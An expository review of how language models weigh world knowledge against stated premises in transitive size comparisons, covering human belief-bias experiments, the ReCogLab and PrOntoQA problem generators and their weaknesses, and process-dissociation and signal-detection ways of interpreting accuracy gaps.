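# World knowledge and the prompt in relational reasoning by language models: congruent, reversed and arbitrary problems

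## Relational problems and the two sources of an answer

Relational reasoning means drawing conclusions from statements about how things compare or connect, such as which of two animals is larger or which of two events came earlier. Large language models tend to do it more accurately when the statements agree with the facts of the world, as they do in this problem: if a whale is larger than a dolphin, and a dolphin is larger than a goldfish, is a whale larger than a goldfish? Reversing the animals gives a problem that contradicts the facts. If a goldfish is larger than a dolphin, and a dolphin is larger than a whale, is a goldfish larger than a whale? Anyone who accepts the statements has to answer yes to both questions, because both have the same form: A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, so A is larger than C.

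Without the statements, though, people would answer only one of the two problems correctly. They would say yes to the question about the whale, which is right, because most people know roughly how big whales are. They would say no to the question about the goldfish, which is wrong given the statements in that problem. Memory can replace the statements in the true version but leads to an error in the reversed one. Researchers call the statements that a reasoner must take as true *premises*. A problem is *congruent* if its premises follow the real order of the items, and *reversed* if they run exactly the other way.

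A language model also has two sources for an answer. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside the function, billions of them in a typical large model. Training sets the weights by running the function over an enormous body of text and repeatedly changing them slightly so that the words that really came next become more probable. Because that text includes passages about whales and goldfish, a trained model that receives the bare question about the whale will give "yes" a high probability, even though nobody entered a table of animal sizes. The weights normally stay fixed after training, including during a conversation.

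The *prompt* is the text the model receives when somebody uses it: the premises, the question and any instructions. As the model processes the question, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so a premise about goldfish can affect the calculation at the point where the answer is due. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use two everyday cases to contrast answering from existing knowledge with answering from the premises. Hardly anyone has ever compared the sizes of windmills and toasters, but people can tell at once from what they already know that windmills are larger. If Leo is taller than Max, Max than Owen and Owen than Zoe, a reader can work out that Leo is taller than Zoe, but only by linking the statements, since the names give no information about height.

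The division is between sources of facts. The skill of linking premises also comes from training and is stored in the weights, so a model uses its weights even when it solves the problem about Leo and Zoe. But the weights contain no information about who is taller.

### Transitive inference, symbolic distance and the content effect

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Larger than" and "earlier than" are transitive, but "is a friend of" is not. *Transitive inference* means inferring an unstated relation of this kind from stated ones. Researchers have long studied it in child development, and experimenters have found forms of it in pigeons, rats and monkeys as well as in people.

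Linear ordering problems are appealing as a test partly because a few premises can determine many unstated pairs. Ordering n items in a line takes only n − 1 premises, one for each pair of neighbours. These determine the order of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, including (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 that no premise mentions. Three animals give one unstated pair, while nine animals take eight premises and give 28.

*Symbolic distance* is the number of steps between two items in an ordering. In the chain whale, dolphin, salmon, goldfish, the whale is at distance 1 from the dolphin and distance 3 from the goldfish. A question at distance 1 requires no inference, because one premise already contains the answer. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025), which presents a program for generating relational problems, therefore treats such questions as a test of finding a sentence in a text. Questions at longer distances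 require linking more premises. In a congruent problem, a longer distance usually also means a more obvious difference in size, so it can make the answer harder to work out from the premises but easier to recall from world knowledge.

A *content effect* is a difference in accuracy between problems of the same logical form that comes from what the problems are about. "X is bigger than Y" implies "Y is smaller than X" for any X and Y, so a perfectly abstract reasoner would do equally well whether a problem said that seas are bigger than puddles or that puddles are bigger than seas. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, took the idea and much of the method for testing it from experiments on people.

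### Belief and logic in people

Those experiments go back to the 1920s. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) criticized many of them, because some used badly worded problems and others found weak effects without testing whether they were more than chance. Their own study became the model for later work. It used syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about three categories. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

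Evans and his co-authors crossed validity with believability by exchanging terms, which gave them four kinds of problem from the same vocabulary. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is plainly true, but swapping the two terms gives "some cigarettes are not addictive", which strikes most people as false. Suppose the premises are that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive. The inexpensive addictive things cannot be cigarettes, so the believable conclusion follows. Now suppose instead that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are. The unbelievable conclusion now follows, but the believable one does not, because every addictive thing might still be a cigarette.

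In the first experiment 24 students each judged one problem of each kind. The premises sat inside passages of about 80 words that resembled newspaper items, one of them on the behaviour of police dogs. The instructions told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two larger experiments varied the procedure. The percentages of conclusions that the students accepted as valid were these:

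| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92 percent of believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. When logic and belief led to the same answer, students were right 92 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, they were right only 27 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Logic still had some effect, since students accepted 46 percent of the unbelievable conclusions that followed and only 8 percent of those that did not.

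The second and third experiments addressed the possibility that the students had missed the premises in the prose or misunderstood the task. In the second, one group saw only the premises, without a passage, and the bias persisted. In the third, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress logical necessity and repeated the key sentence at the end. Students still accepted two thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions.

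Recordings of students thinking aloud give some idea of how they reached their answers. On problems with an invalid but believable conclusion, students who talked only about the conclusion sided with belief 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who worked from the premises towards the conclusion. A student's answer to one conflict problem barely predicted their answer to the next, so the students did not seem to divide into logical people and credulous ones. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within the same person.

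The same thing may not happen with whales and goldfish. In the Plymouth experiments, the premises neither proved nor contradicted the invalid conclusions, so a student with a loose idea of "necessarily follows" might accept a plausible one. In a complete ordering, by contrast, the premises contradict any conclusion that does not follow. Banks (2009), in *An Activation-Based Account of Belief Bias in Relational Reasoning*, separated the two situations in problems about the order of historical events. Belief swayed his 32 participants when the premises left the conclusion open and the participants also had to remember a five-digit number. He found no reliable effect of belief when the premises ruled the conclusion out.

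Andrews (2010), in *Belief-based and analytic processing in transitive inference depends on premise integration difficulty*, nevertheless found belief bias in transitive inference. She used the same four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable conclusions. Across three experiments, she varied how hard the premises were to combine by changing the time allowed, the order of the premises (helpful or scrambled), or how easy the relational words were to process. Scott (2021), in *Investigating single-process and dual-process theories of transitive reasoning*, gives the times as 20 and 10 seconds. Accuracy and confidence were lower in every condition when logic and belief conflicted. People relied less on belief when the premises were easier to combine. Andrews described this as the first evidence of belief bias in transitive inference, but that is fair only on a narrow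 reading, because Banks and others had already studied belief in reasoning about temporal order.

Andrews's later study with Hewitt-Stubbs, *Further Exploration of the Belief Bias in Transitive Inference* (2015), added neutral problems, about which people have no beliefs either way and which the four-way design lacks. The 230 participants judged believable, unbelievable and neutral conclusions. Belief and logic conflict if, for example, the premises are that a horse is larger than a mouse and the mouse is larger than an elephant. A person with belief bias then accepts the invalid conclusion that the elephant is larger than the horse. Compared with neutral problems, participants were better at rejecting invalid conclusions that were also unbelievable and, by a smaller margin, at accepting valid ones that were also believable. Belief suggested the correct answer in both cases, so participants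 could have made the same gains by relying on belief alone.

The most recent of these human experiments resembles the tests that researchers now give to language models. Russin and colleagues showed people eight statements, in scrambled sequence, that ordered nine animals by weight, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. They never asked about the heaviest or the lightest animal, because each appears in only one statement, always on the same side, and a reader can often place it without linking statements. The statements followed the animals' real weights for 49 participants and an arbitrary, *shuffled* order for 50 others, which agreed with reality on exactly half of the questions. The shuffled group was less accurate, and its errors fell especially on the questions where the statements contradicted the real weights.

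### Better reasoning, or recall in its place

Even in people, a gap of this kind is hard to interpret. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, explain how the usual reading of acceptance rates can mislead. Suppose a person calls an argument valid whenever it feels strong enough to pass a threshold. The feeling of strength follows a bell curve, and the curve for valid arguments lies one standard deviation above the curve for invalid ones. With the threshold midway between the curves, she accepts 69 percent of valid arguments and 31 percent of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one and a half standard deviations, she accepts 98 and 84 percent, a difference of 14 points. The smaller difference makes her look like a much worse reasoner, even though she can still tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally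 well.

Trippas and colleagues used a model of this type to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability does not generally change how well people distinguish valid from invalid arguments, although its influence varied with individual reasoning ability. Believable conclusions seem mostly to make people more willing to judge an argument valid.

Researchers on language models have borrowed the experimental design from this literature, keeping the logic fixed and comparing performance on true and untrue content. The human results are not evidence about models, and Liu and colleagues caution that entirely different mechanisms could produce the same effect in people and in machines. But the same difficulty of interpretation arises with models. Suppose a model gets the whale problem right and its reversed twin wrong. Familiar content may have helped the model link the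 premises, or the model may have ignored the premises and answered from its weights, or it may have drawn on both. A correct "yes" is consistent with all three explanations, so better performance on true content could reflect better reasoning, recall in place of reasoning, or both.

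## How the test problems are built

Writing problems by hand that keep the logic fixed and vary the content is slow. Published problems can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without solving anything. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote ReCogLab, a program that generates problems on demand, so anyone who suspects a leak can produce new problems of the same kind.

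### From a settings file to a question

ReCogLab covers four types of task: comparisons, friendship networks, syllogisms and questions about structured family records. The comparisons are of age, size or weight. Age problems use people's first names, which don't indicate who is older, so the tests of world knowledge use the size and weight of objects.

A user starts with a configuration, a file of settings that fixes the task, the number of items, the kind of items and whether the premises should agree with the real world. The user also supplies a seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices. The same configuration and seed always produce the same problems if the user keeps to one version of JAX, the software library that generates the random numbers. Liu and colleagues mention in the guide to their code that different versions of JAX can turn the same seed into different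 choices. To reproduce the published problems exactly, a user needs version 0.4.33.

The program then builds a graph with a point for each item and an arrow for each comparison. For the tests of world knowledge, the graph is a single chain in which each item connects to the next, so every question has an answer. In a branching graph, two items might both be smaller than a third, with no way to tell which of the two is larger. Liu and colleagues use branching graphs in a separate test of whether models recognise that a question has no answer.

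The program uses templates to turn each arrow into a sentence. One setting lets it rewrite "A is larger than B" as "B is smaller than A", which changes the wording but not the fact. Another controls whether the sentences follow the order of the chain, its reverse or a scrambled order. The program then picks two items, fills in a question about them and computes the answer from their places in the chain, so no person or model has to judge which answer is right.

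One of the printed examples has 20 objects and 19 premises in scrambled order, and ends by asking whether a pill is smaller than an oyster. Only two of the premises are needed to answer. In one, a paperweight is larger than an oyster. In the other, about two-thirds of the way down the list, the paperweight is smaller than a pill. The pill must then be larger than the oyster, so the answer is no. A model has to find these two premises among 17 others and combine them.

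The guide to the code opens with a simpler example that has the wrong answer. In it, a dog is bigger than an apple and smaller than a fire truck, but the answer to whether the apple is smaller than the fire truck is listed as "No". This looks like an error in the guide rather than the program, because all six comparison problems in the paper's appendix have correct answers.

A new seed should change the problems without making them harder or easier. Liu and colleagues checked this by generating 30 sets of 200 problems for each of eight configurations and giving them to three models. Accuracy was similar across seeds. All eight configurations were friendship networks, so the evidence is indirect for comparisons of size.

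### One chain in four conditions

To write a premise that agrees with the world, the program needs data on how big things are. Liu and colleagues collected 540 common physical objects, such as a fire truck and a shoebox. They had Google's language model Gemini Pro suggest many candidates whose size and mass would be consistent and easy to measure. They then asked it to estimate each object's size in metres and weight in kilograms. Sorting any selection of objects by these estimates gives the order that counts as real.

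Congruent problems follow that order. Liu and colleagues reverse it for the incongruent problems, so every incongruent problem in ReCogLab is a reversed problem. They also made random-string problems by replacing each object's name with a code of five random letters and digits, such as 3Am4O or gj1Bx. A model cannot have learned from its training which of these two is larger.

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) adopted these three conditions and added a fourth, which they call "permuted", with the real objects in shuffled order. They generated 1,000 problems of 20 items each for every condition.

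A chain of five objects shows how the conditions differ. From largest to smallest, their real order is fire truck, piano, suitcase, shoebox, thimble. In the table, ">" means "is larger than", and the answer from memory is the one a model would give if it knew the real sizes and ignored the premises.

| Condition | Premises | Question | Correct answer | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | fire truck > piano; piano > suitcase; suitcase > shoebox; shoebox > thimble | Is the piano larger than the shoebox? | Yes | Yes |
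| Reversed | thimble > shoebox; shoebox > suitcase; suitcase > piano; piano > fire truck | Is the piano larger than the shoebox? | No | Yes |
| Shuffled | suitcase > shoebox; shoebox > fire truck; fire truck > piano; piano > thimble | Is the piano larger than the shoebox? | No | Yes |
| Random-string | 7kQ2d > mX41r; mX41r > B9tzw; B9tzw > p3VhL; p3VhL > Yc08n | Is mX41r larger than p3VhL? | Yes | None |

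Each question is at distance 2, so a model working from the premises always has to link two of them. A model answering from memory gets this question wrong in both the reversed and the shuffled problems, but on other questions the results differ. If the question is whether the fire truck is larger than the thimble, the answer from memory is still wrong in the reversed problem but right in the shuffled one, where the fire truck is larger than the piano and the piano is larger than the thimble.

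Five objects make ten pairs. Recalling the objects' real sizes gives the right answer for all ten pairs in the congruent problem, none in the reversed problem and six in this shuffled problem. Another shuffle might give three or seven, but the average over many random orders is five. A model could solve every reversed problem without linking any premises, by recalling the real sizes and giving the opposite answer. Shuffled problems rule out this shortcut because it would be right only about half the time.

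### Choosing a prompt for each model

A model can answer the same problem differently depending on the instructions that come with it. Liu and colleagues had ten prompts to choose from for comparisons, five that they used for all tasks and five written for this one. The plainest contains only the problem. Several require a one-word answer, while others instruct the model to think through the problem or go step by step before answering. A small program called a parser then extracts the yes or no from the model's response.

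Liu and colleagues tried the prompts and parsers on 50 validation problems and kept the best combination for each model, so that every model could "play to their strength". They then tested the models on between 250 and 1,000 new problems. Because these problems were new, the choice of prompt and parser could not be tuned to them. They found that even models from the same family did best with different prompts.

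This is a reasonable way to find out how well each model can do. It is less suitable for comparing the effect of world knowledge across models, because one model may have written out its reasoning while another answered in a single word. If the model that wrote out its reasoning shows a smaller gap between congruent and reversed problems, the prompt could be the cause. The same uncertainty would arise within a single model if its prompt differed between conditions.

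Fifty problems is also a small sample for choosing among ten prompts. If a model's true accuracy with some prompt is 80 percent, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a prompt can easily score highest by luck. The final scores are more precise. At the same accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points with 250 problems and 1.3 points with 1,000.

Geerts and colleagues instead told every model to answer only yes or no and limited the length of its output. They set the reasoning allowance to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before the visible answer. They used the lowest available reasoning setting for the three GPT-5 models, which may still have done some reasoning. Their baseline figures therefore come close to measuring direct answers for all the models. They also ran versions of each problem with an instruction to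 picture the items on a number line or a circle.

### Weak points in the construction

The problems use Gemini Pro's estimates as the real sizes, so errors in its ranking make the influence of memory look smaller than it is. If Gemini Pro ranks two objects wrongly, a problem labelled congruent contains a false comparison and its reversed twin contains the true one. With no ranking errors, a model that answered from a perfect memory of the real sizes, without using the premises, would score 100 percent on congruent problems and 0 percent on reversed ones. If the ranking were wrong for a tenth of the questions, the model would score 90 and 10 percent, and the gap would shrink from 100 points to 80.

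Gemini Pro is also one of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested, so its own mistakes about size could count as correct in the congruent condition. A model from another company would benefit only if it made the same mistakes.

Some comparisons have no clear answer even for a well-informed person. Two of the questions in the appendix are whether a ribbon is smaller than a paperweight and whether a trowel is larger than a birthday cake. A ribbon can be much longer than a paperweight but take up less space, and a trowel may be longer than a birthday cake but is less bulky. Memory gives no firm answer to questions like these, so reversing the premises creates little conflict.

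More seriously, ReCogLab does not check what the tested model has already learned. Calling a problem congruent assumes that the order from Gemini Pro is also stored in the weights of a far smaller model such as Gemma 2B. Russin and colleagues check this in their own experiments by asking language models about five real-world orderings, such as countries by population, without showing any relations in the prompt. This directly measures what each model can answer from its weights. The same could be done for ReCogLab with little extra work by asking each question once without its premises. Researchers could then analyse separately the pairs a model has learned, the pairs it gets wrong and the pairs on which it is guessing.

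The random-string problems remove world knowledge, but they also use names that may be harder to match across premises. A model processes text as *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words. "Piano" is likely to be one or two tokens, but a code such as mX41r will usually break into several short tokens that rarely occur together in ordinary text. To link two premises, the model has to match that sequence of tokens in both, which could be harder than matching "piano" even if world knowledge made no difference. If accuracy is lower with codes than with congruent objects, the strings themselves may be part of the reason. The shuffled problems avoid this difficulty because they use the same names as the congruent ones.

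A chain also makes some questions easier than they look, because a model can compare two neighbours, or any pair that includes an end item, without linking premises. With 20 items there are 190 possible pairs. Of these, 19 are neighbours and another 35 include an end item, so if the program draws pairs evenly, 28 percent of questions are this easy. This affects every condition alike, so it should not create a gap between conditions, but it can make an existing gap look smaller because a model can get these questions right in all conditions.

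The three object problems in the appendix order the objects alphabetically, neither following nor reversing their real sizes. In the first, the 19 premises give the order, from smallest to largest, as apple, audio interface, ceiling, cello, drum, eye pin and so on up to watermelon, so a ceiling is smaller than a cello and a drum is smaller than an eye pin. The people in the three age problems are also in alphabetical order. One chain puts "CD" before "Cap", as a computer does when it sorts capital letters ahead of lower-case ones, which suggests that a program sorted the names.

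Alphabetical order has nothing to do with size, so these three problems are in effect shuffled ones. Their heading describes them only as comparisons of objects and does not assign them to a condition, so they do not prove that the congruent and incongruent sets were built incorrectly. Sample premises from Geerts and colleagues, who used the same generator, suggest that the sets match their labels. The congruent sample makes a sea turtle smaller than a stage, and the incongruent sample makes a pill larger than a tomato. But if any of the test sets did run alphabetically, they would contain an unintended shortcut, because a model could tell which of two objects was larger from their first letters, without using its knowledge of the objects or the chain of premises.

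### Categories in place of sizes

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced an earlier generator, PrOntoQA, which builds each problem from a small hierarchy of three to ten concepts. A typical problem gives rules about cats, carnivores and mammals, adds that Fae is a cat, and asks whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. The model has to reason that cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore, and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The program can vary the length of this argument and the order of the sentences. Saparov and He used arguments of one, three and five steps, with 400 problems for each combination of settings.

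The hierarchies are true, false or fictional. True ones use real categories in their real relations. False ones keep the real names but arrange them at random, which is likely to produce statements such as "All mammals are cats". Fictional ones use invented names such as "wumpus". The true and fictional types correspond roughly to ReCogLab's congruent and random-string problems, although "wumpus" looks much more like an ordinary word than 3Am4O does. The false type is closer to a shuffled problem than to a reversed one, because a random arrangement does not consistently contradict the facts and may include a true statement by accident.

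Saparov and He took more care than Liu and colleagues to block shortcuts. In an early form of their problems, the property in the question appeared in only one rule. If the question was whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, a model only had to find the rule about vertebrates and check it for the word "not". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, got almost every answer right when this shortcut was available. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a sentence that attaches the opposite property to an unrelated category, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate". Two rules then mention vertebrates, so the model has to work out which one applies to Sally.

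PrOntoQA checks the model's reasoning as well as its answer, while ReCogLab scores only the final yes or no on its comparison problems. Each PrOntoQA prompt contains eight problems solved in written steps, followed by a new one to solve the same way. Because the sentences are regular, a program can translate each step the model writes into logic and check whether it follows from what came before. The program can detect when the model has skipped a step or used a rule that isn't in the problem.

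The true condition also has a weakness, because Saparov and He wrote only three real hierarchies by hand. They drew the eight solved problems and the test problem independently. If each hierarchy was equally likely, about 96 percent of prompts, or 1 − (2/3)⁸, would have included at least one solved problem with the same hierarchy as the test problem. They generated a new false hierarchy for each problem, so the same names could be related differently from one solved problem to the next. A model might therefore do better on the true problems partly because the prompt repeated their facts, and not only because it had learned those facts in training.

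## What a difference in accuracy can show

A model that relied entirely on a perfect memory of the real sizes would score 100 percent on congruent problems, 0 percent on reversed ones and about 50 percent on shuffled and random-string problems. A model that used only the premises would get the same score in all four conditions, though not necessarily 100 percent. High accuracy on congruent problems alone therefore doesn't show that a model can draw inferences from the premises.

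Real models fall in between. Suppose one scores 90 percent on congruent problems and 40 percent on reversed ones (these figures are invented). It must be using the premises some of the time, because a model that relied on memory alone and got 90 percent of the congruent problems right would get only 10 percent of the reversed ones right. But the two scores are consistent with more than one estimate of how well the model reasons, depending on how it combines memory with the premises.

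### Two ways of combining memory and premises

On a *premises-first* account, the model solves a share r of the problems from the premises. On the rest it gives the answer from memory with probability k and the opposite answer otherwise. Memory is right on congruent problems and wrong on reversed ones, so the congruent accuracy C and the reversed accuracy V are

C = r + (1 − r)k

V = r + (1 − r)(1 − k)

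Adding the two equations removes k and leaves C + V = 1 + r. With the invented scores, r = 0.90 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.30, and k is about 0.86. The model solves 30 percent of the problems from the premises and mostly follows memory on the others.

On a *memory-first* account, the model answers a share m of the problems from memory without consulting the premises. It answers the rest from the premises, with accuracy a. Then

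C = m + (1 − m)a

V = (1 − m)a

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m = 0.50, and a is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80. This model answers half of the problems from memory and gets 80 percent of the others right.

The table sets out what each account predicts, in percent, next to the two extreme cases.

| | Congruent | Reversed | Shuffled | Random-string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
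| Premises only, 80 percent accurate | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Premises first | 90 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| Memory first | 90 | 40 | 65 | 80 |

Average accuracy on shuffled problems cannot distinguish the two mixed accounts. Half of the questions agree with reality and half do not, so any account in which only that agreement matters predicts the average of 90 and 40 percent. The two accounts make different predictions for random strings, where there is nothing to recall. The premises-first model solves 30 percent of the problems and guesses on the rest, so it scores 65 percent. The memory-first model uses the premises every time and scores 80 percent.

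Some of that 80 percent would be luck. A model that guesses whenever it fails to link the premises must link them in 60 percent of the problems to score 80 percent. With real objects, the memory-first model uses the premises on only half the problems, so it solves 30 percent of all problems from them, the same share as on the premises-first account. The two accounts differ in what the model could do without familiar objects.

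Both calculations assume that the model links premises equally well whether they are true or false, and that it is equally inclined to follow memory in both conditions. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the two scores. The calculations also treat all questions alike. In a long chain, a fire truck and a thimble may be many premises apart, which makes the comparison hard to work out but very easy to recall. Memory would then be most reliable on the questions where the model is most likely to fail at linking the premises. If the scores were 70 and 20 percent, r would be −0.10, which is impossible for a share, so at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

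### Process dissociation

Psychologists have used the premises-first algebra for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces it to Larry Jacoby, who in 1991 published process dissociation, a method for separating deliberate recollection from an automatic sense of familiarity. In one of Jacoby's experiments, people first read some words and solved anagrams of others, then heard a second set of words. On one test they were told to call a word "old" if it had appeared anywhere in the experiment, and on the other only if they had heard it.

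If someone had only read a word, recollection and familiarity both lead to the answer "old" in the first test. If the two are independent and have probabilities R and F, the chance of that answer is R + F(1 − R). In the second test, a person who recollects reading the word will reject it, so "old" comes only from familiarity without recollection, with probability F(1 − R). Subtracting the second probability from the first gives R.

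Congruent problems correspond to the first test, because memory and premises lead to the same answer. Reversed problems correspond to the second, because following memory produces an error. The invented model gives the answer from memory in 90 percent of congruent problems and 60 percent of reversed ones, so the difference is again 0.30. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* uses the same formulas for a task in which people see a face and then decide whether an object is a gun or a tool. An association between Black faces and guns helps when the object is a gun and misleads when it is a tool. *ABrox*, which presents software for comparing statistical models, draws this account as a branching tree in which automatic processing determines the response only if controlled processing fails.

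Jacoby's main defence of the method was that some changes affect one estimate but not the other. For example, distracting people while they study lowers the estimate of recollection but barely changes the estimate of familiarity. Balota also describes how Lindsay and Jacoby applied the method to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that names either the same colour (congruent) or a different one (incongruent). When most trials were congruent, the estimated influence of the colour was 0.84 and that of the word was 0.56. When most trials were incongruent, the colour estimate was similar, at 0.88, but the word estimate fell to 0.30.

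That drop complicates applying the method to reversed problems. People relied less on the word when it usually misled them. All 19 premises in a reversed problem with 20 objects contradict the real sizes, so a model might likewise give memory less weight there than in a congruent problem. Then k would differ between the conditions, and two equations could no longer determine r.

Critics have also attacked the independence assumption. Curran and Hintzman found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated, which Jacoby and Shrout attributed to averaging over people or words. In another experiment by Curran and Hintzman, longer study raised recollection but lowered familiarity, which should not have fallen. Jacoby replied that the instructions had led people to use a different strategy, and he got the expected result after changing the instructions.

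### What the question asks

Instructions are a problem for ReCogLab too. The question in one of its printed examples is only "Is Pill smaller than Oyster?". A pill is normally smaller than an oyster, but the statements in the problem imply that it is not, so the answer is "no" if the model should go by the statements and "yes" if it should use world knowledge. None of the ten prompts that Liu and colleagues tried specifies which to use when they conflict. Some of the prompts call the problem a "relational reasoning question", which is a hint, but the prompts differed between models, so some models may have had this hint and others not.

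A model that answers "yes" may therefore have made no mistake in inference, but taken the question to be about real pills and oysters, which is a fair reading. That reading lowers only the reversed and shuffled scores, because in congruent problems both readings have the same answer, and in random-string problems there is no real order to ask about. On either mixed account, the lower scores would look like reliance on memory.

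Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the cognitive scientists Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen. Reasoning *to* an interpretation means deciding what a problem is about and which logic applies to it, and reasoning *from* an interpretation means drawing conclusions once that is decided. A wrong answer about the pill could come from either stage.

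Researchers could easily test this by asking each question in two forms, one beginning "According to the statements" and the other "In reality". If the first form removes most of the gap, the original question was probably unclear. A model that answers both forms correctly can keep the two orderings apart. Clearer wording may not remove the whole effect, though. Belief still influenced the students tested by Evans and colleagues even when the instructions were more explicit.

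### A habit of answering "yes"

Language models can also favour one answer regardless of the problem. Liu and colleagues found a preference for "yes" in a test where the premises did not always determine the answer. When they did not, models that gave a definite answer anyway tended to answer "yes". When they did, the models were less likely to treat the answer as determined if it was "no", although working out that B is not larger than A is no harder than working out that A is larger than B.

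Jiang and Zhai found a more extreme case in problems about people standing in a line. The correct answer to half of their questions was "yes", but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 78 percent of the time and scored 70.9 percent when the premises used "left" and "right". These figures imply that it got about 99 percent of the "yes" questions right and only about 43 percent of the "no" questions. Its accuracy was 93.1 percent when the premises described the same orderings with "in front of" and "behind". A tendency to answer "yes" that changes this much with the wording could also differ between "larger than" and "smaller than", so a single figure per model cannot correct for it.

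If "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions in every condition, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50 percent in each and shows no gap. The same model shows a gap if the proportion differs between conditions, even though it ignores the premises. ReCogLab has a mechanism that discards a new problem if its answer is already twice as common as the rarer answer, which still allows an imbalance of about two to one. At that limit, the model could score 67 percent in one condition and 33 percent in another.

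### Improbable sentences

Premises that contradict the facts may be harder to process. Sentences like "a minnow is larger than a whale" are rare in the text a language model learns from, so the model may use the relation they state less accurately. Trippas and colleagues describe a similar theory about people, by Guyote and Sternberg, in which unbelievable content makes premises harder to combine. On this explanation, content affects how well the model reasons, even if the model doesn't recall any sizes when it answers.

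If the "yes" and "no" answers are balanced, difficulty alone can lower a model's accuracy only to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. The invented score of 40 percent on reversed problems therefore requires something that favours the wrong answer, such as recall of the real order. If the score had been 60 percent, difficulty alone could have explained the whole gap. A reversed score clearly below 50 percent is thus much better evidence of interference from memory than a large gap in which the reversed score is still above 50 percent.

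### Bias or weaker reasoning

Researchers on human belief bias have disagreed about a closely related question. In the first experiment by Evans and his co-authors, validity affected the students' acceptance rates only when the conclusions were unbelievable. For decades most psychologists took such results to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, and built theories to explain why.

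Klauer and colleagues (2000) and Dube and colleagues (2010) objected to this reading, arguing that a difference between acceptance rates measures reasoning only under assumptions that the data contradict. Klauer's group still concluded that believability affects how well people tell valid from invalid arguments, while Dube's group concluded that it affects only how willing they are to accept an argument.

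Dube and colleagues based their case on *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curves. Participants rate each argument on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". For each possible cut-off on the scale, researchers count the arguments rated above it as accepted, and plot the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones. A person who becomes more willing to accept arguments moves along the curve, while one who gets better at telling valid from invalid arguments moves to a higher curve. Dube and colleagues found that arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve.

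Trippas and colleagues suspected that pooling had distorted this analysis. In their example, two people are equally good at the task. For both, the average strength of valid arguments is one standard deviation above that of invalid ones. The cautious person accepts 31 percent of valid and 7 percent of invalid arguments, and the lenient one accepts 84 and 50 percent. Pooling their answers gives 57 and 28 percent, which corresponds to a distance of only 0.76 standard deviations, less than for either person alone. An average over language models or prompts has the same defect if they differ in their tendency towards "yes".

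Their meta-analysis therefore estimated differences between people, arguments and studies separately. The distance between valid and invalid arguments was 0.62 standard deviations for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped widely. The data favoured a difference of practically zero over an unrestricted one by a factor of about seven, so Dube's group was right on average.

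However, the average combined two different patterns. For 182 people in one of the studies, Trippas and colleagues also had scores on three short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Among the 111 who solved at least one puzzle, the distance was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, so the better reasoners discriminated more sharply when they disbelieved the conclusion. Among the 71 who solved none, the distances were 0.49 and 0.55, a small difference, if any, in the opposite direction.

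This analysis gives a third account of the invented scores. If the model does equally well on "yes" and "no" questions, then when memory favours "yes", it says "yes" to 90 percent of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and 60 percent of those whose correct answer is "no". When memory favours "no", the figures are 40 and 10 percent. Both pairs correspond to a distance of 1.03 standard deviations, so on this account memory shifts the threshold for saying "yes" by about one and a half standard deviations without changing the model's ability to use the premises. With the threshold in the middle, the model would score 70 percent on random strings, compared with 65 and 80 percent under the other two accounts.

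A shifted threshold need not be a superficial bias, because a model that added a fixed amount of evidence from memory to the evidence from the premises would produce the same percentages. Two overall scores also don't show that the distance is the same in both cases, because the assumption about "yes" and "no" questions guarantees it. To test this, researchers would have to report four percentages, one for each combination of the right answer and the answer from memory. For direct answers, they could also draw an ROC curve, using the probability that the model gives to "yes" as a confidence rating.

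### Endpoint questions and paired scoring

Even a perfect score on problems without familiar content does not prove that a model links premises. Jiang and Zhai tested six models on lines of 4 to 1,024 people and always asked about the two people at the ends. A model can answer these questions from a single premise. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and treat the length of the line as a measure of how much text the model must handle, not how many steps it can reason through.

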